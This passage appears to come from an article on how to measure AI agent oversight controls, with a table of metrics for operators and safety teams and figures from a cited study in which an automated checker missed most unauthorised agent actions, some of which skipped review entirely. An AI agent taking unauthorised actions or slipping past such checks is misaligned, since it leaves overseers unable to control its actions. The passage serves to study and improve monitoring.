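| Operator | How much work will the control prevent? | Tasks that succeed only without the control | All tasks people want done |
| Safety team | Does the checker judge legitimate actions well? | False blocks | Legitimate actions it reviewed |
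| Safety team | How much danger gets past the whole system? | Dangerous actions allowed | All dangerous actions, reviewed or not |

Operators should count the human attention spent on failed tasks too, which HITL load leaves out. Users should check how much work a rate is based on, since the pilots' three surprises a year depend on how often each pilot flies.

A safety team also needs the miss rate among reviewed actions, because comparing it with the miss rate among all dangerous actions separates the checker's mistakes from the actions it never reviewed. In the study by Ji and colleagues, auto mode missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it reviewed (70%) and 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions overall (81%). The other 51 were file edits that skipped the checker. Even a perfect checker would therefore have missed 36% of unauthorised actions, and only reviewing more kinds of action could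 reduce that figure.

Companies could serve all three groups by publishing counts instead of a single percentage. OpenAI's snapshot nearly does this, but readers would also need to know how many tasks and sessions the 10,000 actions came from, how the 7 denials were distributed across those tasks and sessions, and how many were mistaken.
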